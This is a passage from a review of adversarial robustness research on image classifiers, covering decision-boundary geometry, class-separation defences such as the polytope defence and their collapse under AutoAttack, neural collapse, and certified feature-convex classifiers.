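Shukla and Banerjee used t-SNE to plot the last-hidden-layer features of nine MNIST images that their generator moved from "4" to "9". They chose these digits because the two are hard to tell apart. The features of the original and altered images formed compact, separate clusters. Shukla and Banerjee drew a line along the main axis of each cluster and another between the cluster centres. From the angles between these lines, they concluded that most altered images followed a well-defined path toward the target class.

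The angles cannot support this conclusion, for the reason given above. The separation is also unsurprising. The classifier had learned to label the originals as 4s and the altered images as 9s, so a flat surface must separate the two groups in its last hidden layer. It is unclear what the points in each cluster represent, because a single image has only one feature vector.

Shukla and Banerjee also report that the altered images' features moved by an average of 2.559 for MNIST and 0.519 for CIFAR-10. Both figures are about 32 times the corresponding pixel changes, which is a surprising coincidence for two separately trained networks. These numbers may be more useful than the plots, but interpreting them requires the distances to the class hulls.

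### Mapping decision boundaries in pixel space

Two papers from 2026 measure decision boundaries in pixel space without first reducing the data to two dimensions.

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimated the size of a decision boundary from a thin layer around it. The points within a small distance ε of a boundary fill a volume of about 2ε times the boundary's area. In a unit square with ε = 0.01, the layer around a straight boundary from side to side covers 2 per cent of the square. The layer around a winding boundary three times as long covers about 6 per cent. They estimated this share for a network by drawing 100,000 random points, applying FGSM with a very small ε and counting how often the label changed.

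They measured the space of input images, although their abstract mentions "feature spaces". They sampled points near the training images and near places where the straight line between two training images of different classes crosses a boundary. Their networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 were small, with last hidden layers of 100 to 1,024 units. They varied dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, from 0 to 50 per cent.

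In the convolutional networks, the boundary near training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy, while the boundary between classes generally grew as dropout increased. Burfitt and colleagues conclude that boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy for convolutional networks, but only the measurements near training images fit this. Results for fully connected networks varied with the dataset and the training method. FGSM can miss a nearby boundary where the gradient is almost zero, so the method may underestimate the size of the boundaries in very confident networks.

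In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied much larger networks, a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70 trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 correctly classified test images, they searched for the shortest pixel change that alters the label, then for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, and continued until they had up to 50 perpendicular directions. They then measured the distance to the boundary in 100 random directions within the space that these changes span.

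The boundary stayed close in many directions. For the ordinary network, a change of length 0.25, equivalent to changing each pixel value by about one brightness step, reduced accuracy from 95 to 2 per cent in the first direction and to 10 per cent in the tenth. For the adversarially trained network, the same change reduced accuracy from 91 to 80 per cent in the first direction and had no effect in the tenth. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions and are not isolated points.

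The distances between the 50 directions are less certain because Paiton and colleagues counted only boundary points that are valid images. For the ordinary network, this could leave out up to 60 per cent of the random directions, possibly those in which the boundary is farther away.

They also drew two-dimensional slices through pixel space. Unlike a t-SNE plot, a slice shows true distances and angles, but only within its plane. Boundaries were considerably more curved in the directions found by the attack than in random ones, so random slices, such as those behind the earlier estimates of curvature, can make a boundary look flatter than it is where an attacker would cross it. Adversarial training made boundaries flatter and moved them farther from the images.

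In eight of the ten classes, adversarial training also made the mixture of wrong classes near an image more even than in the ordinary network. The ordinary network's more concentrated mixture would fit the hull account if the wrong classes most common near an image were also those with the nearest hulls in feature space. To test this, one could pass the boundary points through the network and measure their distances to all the class hulls.

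## Training experiments that push the classes apart in feature space

If adversarial examples exist because different classes lie close together in feature space, a network trained to keep the classes far apart should resist attacks. Training experiments can test this directly by changing how the classes are arranged and then counting the errors. The best-known defence of this kind, the polytope defence, lost almost all its accuracy under AutoAttack and LAFEAT, although its developers had reported large gains.

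### The polytope defence

Mustafa and colleagues give each class a centre in feature space, which the network learns along with its weights. For an image with features f and class y, one of K classes with centres c₁, …, c_K, their loss is

‖f − c_y‖ − (1 / (K − 1)) · Σ (‖f − cⱼ‖ + ‖c_y − cⱼ‖), summed over every other class j

The term before the minus sign pulls the features toward the centre of their own class. The sum pushes the features away from the other centres and pushes the centres apart. Mustafa and colleagues describe the result as a separate convex polytope for each class, although the loss contains only distances to centres. They add this loss to the usual cross-entropy loss at the last hidden layer and at two earlier points in the network.

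They tested the defence on five datasets with FGSM, PGD and three other attacks. PGD took ten steps, each a tenth of the maximum change per pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, that maximum was 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.03 for the other three datasets. The table gives their reported accuracy under PGD, in per cent.

| Images | Ordinary training | Separation loss | Separation loss and adversarial training |
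|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0 | 19.9 | 39.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| SVHN | 9.6 | 33.7 | 47.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 25.9 | 36.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the separation loss reduced accuracy on unaltered images by less than half a percentage point. It worked best when applied to several layers together. Accuracy under PGD was 13.6 per cent when the loss was applied only to the last hidden layer. Applying it only to the first layer gave no protection and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 16 points. The MNIST results are less impressive given that Mądry and colleagues had already reached 89 per cent at the same cap with adversarial training alone.

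A defence can appear robust only because its gradients are a poor guide for attacks, a problem called gradient masking. Mustafa and colleagues checked for three signs of this and found none. In their tests, attacks with many steps succeeded more often than attacks with one, attacks that used the network's own gradients succeeded more often than attacks transferred from another network, and larger changes to the input caused more errors.

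### Claimed and measured accuracy

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and tested it on 49 defended networks without random components. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and a random search that needs no gradients. A network counts as robust on an image only if it classifies the image correctly under all four attacks.

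The table compares the polytope defence with others on CIFAR-10, against attacks that change each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps. A defence by Pang and colleagues also pulls features toward widely spaced class centres. Mao and colleagues combine class separation with adversarial training by using a loss that compares three images at a time, one of them attacked.

| Defence | Accuracy on originals (%) | Claimed accuracy under attack (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
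|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 89.2 | 32.3 | 0.3 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| Pang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 80.9 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| Mao and colleagues | 86.2 | 50.0 | 47.4 |
| Adversarial training alone (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.0 |

The polytope defence kept 0.28 per cent accuracy, classifying about 28 of the 10,000 test images correctly. The claimed accuracy of 32.3 per cent matches neither CIFAR-10 result in the previous table, so it is unclear whether the network Croce and Hein tested had received adversarial training.

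Ordinary PGD would have exposed most of the problem. With 100 steps and five restarts, it reduced accuracy to 17.0 per cent when each step was a tenth of the perturbation cap, and to 4.4 per cent when each step was twice the cap. The original test used ten steps of a tenth of the cap, just enough to reach the cap from the original image, with no steps left to correct the direction. Croce and Hein suspect that when such large steps work best, the defence has made the gradient unreliable, and PGD succeeds by behaving more like a random search.

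The random search, which uses no gradients, left 33.9 per cent accuracy on its own, so the gradient-based attacks were still stronger. The network therefore passed a standard check for gradient masking, even though the original evaluation had greatly overstated its robustness.

The other rows suggest that adversarial training provides nearly all the protection. Pang and colleagues' separation loss gave no protection without it. Mao and colleagues' network kept 3.4 points more than a network of the same architecture with adversarial training alone, so separation may add a little protection when training also includes attacked images.

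### The ratio of gap to sensitivity

Mustafa and colleagues state a condition for robustness that helps explain the failure. An attacker who can change an image by a limited amount can move its features at most some distance λ from their original position. If the closest images of different classes are more than 2λ apart in feature space, the regions their features can reach don't overlap, and some decision boundary can separate those regions.

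The separation loss increases the gap between classes but does nothing to limit λ. It pulls the unaltered images of a class together, which is different from limiting how far an attack can move each one. By the Lipschitz bound, a pixel change of length ε moves the features by at most Lε, so a gap m is certainly large enough if

m / L > 2ε

Suppose the gap m is 4 and L is 20. The condition then holds for pixel changes shorter than 0.1. If training doubles the gap to 8, this limit rises to 0.2 only if L stays at 20. If L also doubles, to 40, the limit is still 0.1.

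A network can reduce the separation loss just by stretching its feature space, which doesn't make it more robust. If it doubles all its features and class centres, every distance in the loss doubles. The loss for an image near its own centre is negative, so it becomes twice as negative. If the last layer also halves its weights, no prediction changes for any image, attacked or not. Mustafa and colleagues don't report how sensitive their features were to pixel changes, so we can't tell how much of the wider gap came from stretching.

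Stretching can also make a network look robust. If the last layer keeps its weights, larger features produce larger scores. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the softmax gives the right class a probability of 0.88. If both scores are 100 times as large, the probability differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in single precision. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, even though the decision boundaries haven't moved.

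For this reason, one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD uses a loss that divides one difference between scores by another, so any common factor cancels. Pang and colleagues' network without adversarial training kept 89.5 per cent accuracy under the cross-entropy version and none under the ratio version. In the polytope defence, the cross-entropy version alone reduced accuracy to 8.2 per cent, so vanishing gradients can't be the main explanation there.

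### Class centres fixed before training

Serban, Poll and Visser (2021), in *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness*, choose a centre, or prototype, for each class before training. They first move ten points in a 100-dimensional output space as far apart as a short optimisation allows, then train a ResNet-18 to map each CIFAR-10 image close to the prototype of its class. They use no adversarial images in training.

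The network classified 92.0 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 51.3 per cent under PGD with 20 steps and 48.4 per cent with 100, while that of an ordinary ResNet-18 fell to zero. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under attack was about 20 per cent. If these figures are correct, they contradict the view that separation alone gives no protection. But Serban and colleagues tested the network only against PGD and attacks transferred from another network. Because the transferred attacks were weaker, they concluded that the network was not masking its gradients, but the polytope defence had passed the same check. Without a test under AutoAttack, the 48.4 per cent is best read as an upper limit.

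Their argument for separation also overlooks how sensitive the network is to its input. They expect the network to withstand large pixel changes because the distance between prototypes is greater than the cap on those changes. But the prototypes are outputs and the cap limits distances between images, so comparing the two is informative only if we know how much the network amplifies a pixel change.

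They also compared the errors with those of an adversarially trained network. For 60 per cent of the classes, both networks most often chose the same wrong class under attack. For example, both most often mistook airplanes for ships. The optimisation placed the prototypes without using any information about what the classes look like. Which wrong class an attack produces therefore seems to depend more on how similar the images are than on how the class centres are spaced.

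### Neural collapse

Ordinary training can separate the classes very widely without any special loss. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, continued training networks after they had classified every training image correctly. The last-layer features of each class shrank toward their mean, a process they call neural collapse. The class means also spread out evenly. Measured from the overall mean, they approach equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two of C classes approaches

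−1 / (C − 1)

For ten classes, the cosine is −1/9, which corresponds to an angle of about 96 degrees, the largest that ten directions can all have with one another. Each class hull shrinks almost to a point. If closeness between classes in feature space were the main cause of adversarial examples, these networks should be very hard to attack, and Papyan and colleagues reported that robustness tends to improve as collapse progresses.

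That improvement is limited. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG network on CIFAR-10 until they reached neural collapse, then attacked the training images with PGD, capped at 8 brightness steps. Targeted attacks succeeded every time, while random noise with a standard deviation of 8 brightness steps hardly disturbed the collapsed features. This is stronger evidence than the failure of the polytope defence against the view that adversarial examples arise simply because classes are close together in feature space, since Su and colleagues measured the separation rather than only training for it.

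The same experiment partly supports the hull account. Even when the attack aimed only to lower the right class's score, the features usually ended up at a small angle to the mean of the wrong class. Su and colleagues call this "cluster leaping". In a collapsed network, each class's weight vector points toward that class's mean, so an attack that raises the class's score pushes features in that direction. But the attacked features varied in length and did not gather tightly around the wrong class's mean, so many must have landed outside that class's hull, which had shrunk almost to a point. The results also apply mainly to training images, since the features of test images don't collapse in this way.

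Su and colleagues then used adversarial training, which trains networks on attacked images, and continued until the networks classified all of these images correctly. The features of both the original and the attacked training images collapsed toward the same class means. TRADES, another method for training robust networks, adds a penalty to the loss for any change that an attack causes in the network's output. With TRADES, the features of each class stayed about ten times as spread out as after adversarial training and never formed the regular arrangement. Networks trained this way are still robust. For example, Croce and Hein measured 53.1 per cent accuracy for one under AutoAttack. Collapse is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness.

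In the early layers of the ordinary networks, attacked images remained closer to their own class. A classifier that picked the nearest class mean in those layers labelled about 40 per cent of the attacked images correctly. The attacks targeted the network's final output, though, so this figure doesn't measure the early-layer classifier's robustness. An attack on that classifier might succeed much more often.

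### Adding noise to feature statistics

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, computed the mean and standard deviation of each feature map for many CIFAR-10 images. Both varied less from image to image after an attack, which suggests that attacks make images harder to tell apart in feature space. Their defence tries to restore the differences between attacked images by adding random noise to these statistics, in proportion to how much each varies within a batch.

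The reported accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack is 50 to 80 per cent for several networks that otherwise failed. That attack minimises the change to each image, so its images tend to lie just across a decision boundary. Croce and Hein left a similar attack out of their tests of randomised defences because even a slight variation in the classifier is likely to undo such a change. The high accuracy may therefore come from the noise and have little to do with restored differences between images.

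### Certificates from a convex classifier

*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) uses the ratio of gap to sensitivity to guarantee robustness when only one of two classes needs protection. In malware filtering, for example, attackers want malware to pass as harmless but have no reason to attempt the reverse. The classifier applies a feature map φ with a known Lipschitz constant L, then a convex function g, and predicts the protected class when g(φ(x)) is positive.

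A convex function never falls below any of its tangent planes. If ∇g is the gradient of g at φ(x), then for any pixel change δ

g(φ(x + δ)) ≥ g(φ(x)) + ∇g · (φ(x + δ) − φ(x)) ≥ g(φ(x)) − ‖∇g‖ L ‖δ‖

The right-hand side stays positive, and the label stays the same, as long as

‖δ‖ < g(φ(x)) / (L ‖∇g‖)

If g(φ(x)) is 3, L is 1.4 and ‖∇g‖ is 5, no change to the input smaller than about 0.43 can alter the label. Scaling up the network's output g doesn't improve this certificate, because ‖∇g‖ grows by the same factor.

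The tangent plane bounds g only from below, so it gives no guarantee for the other class. That class has a convex decision region in the space of φ, so the region contains the convex hull of the class's correctly classified training images. The classifier assigns everything outside the region to the protected class.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on pairs of similar classes, including the digits 3 and 8, cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, and one family of malware against other files. Certifying a cat or dog image took about 0.002 seconds, compared with almost 6 seconds for randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image. The certified limits were as good as or better than those of competing methods when changes were measured by the sum of absolute pixel differences. They were comparable but not the best when changes were measured by Euclidean length or by the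 largest change to any pixel.

The guarantee restricts what the network can learn. For cats and dogs, φ only subtracts the average colour and appends the absolute values of the result, so its features are close to raw pixels. Without φ, the classifier got only 73.4 per cent of its training images right. A perfect score is possible in principle, because no cat image in the training set is a weighted average of the dog images, so a convex region can contain all the dogs and none of the cats. Pfrommer and colleagues leave finding a network that achieves this as an open problem.

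### The most robust CIFAR-10 networks

In Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 network had 89.7 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 59.5 per cent under AutoAttack, with changes capped at 8 brightness steps. It was trained adversarially with extra unlabelled images. The other leading defences were also variants of adversarial training, some with additional data or pre-training. Newer networks have probably exceeded 59.5 per cent under the same attack. The RobustBench leaderboard tracks the best results. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists the AutoAttack accuracy of more than 120 defended networks.
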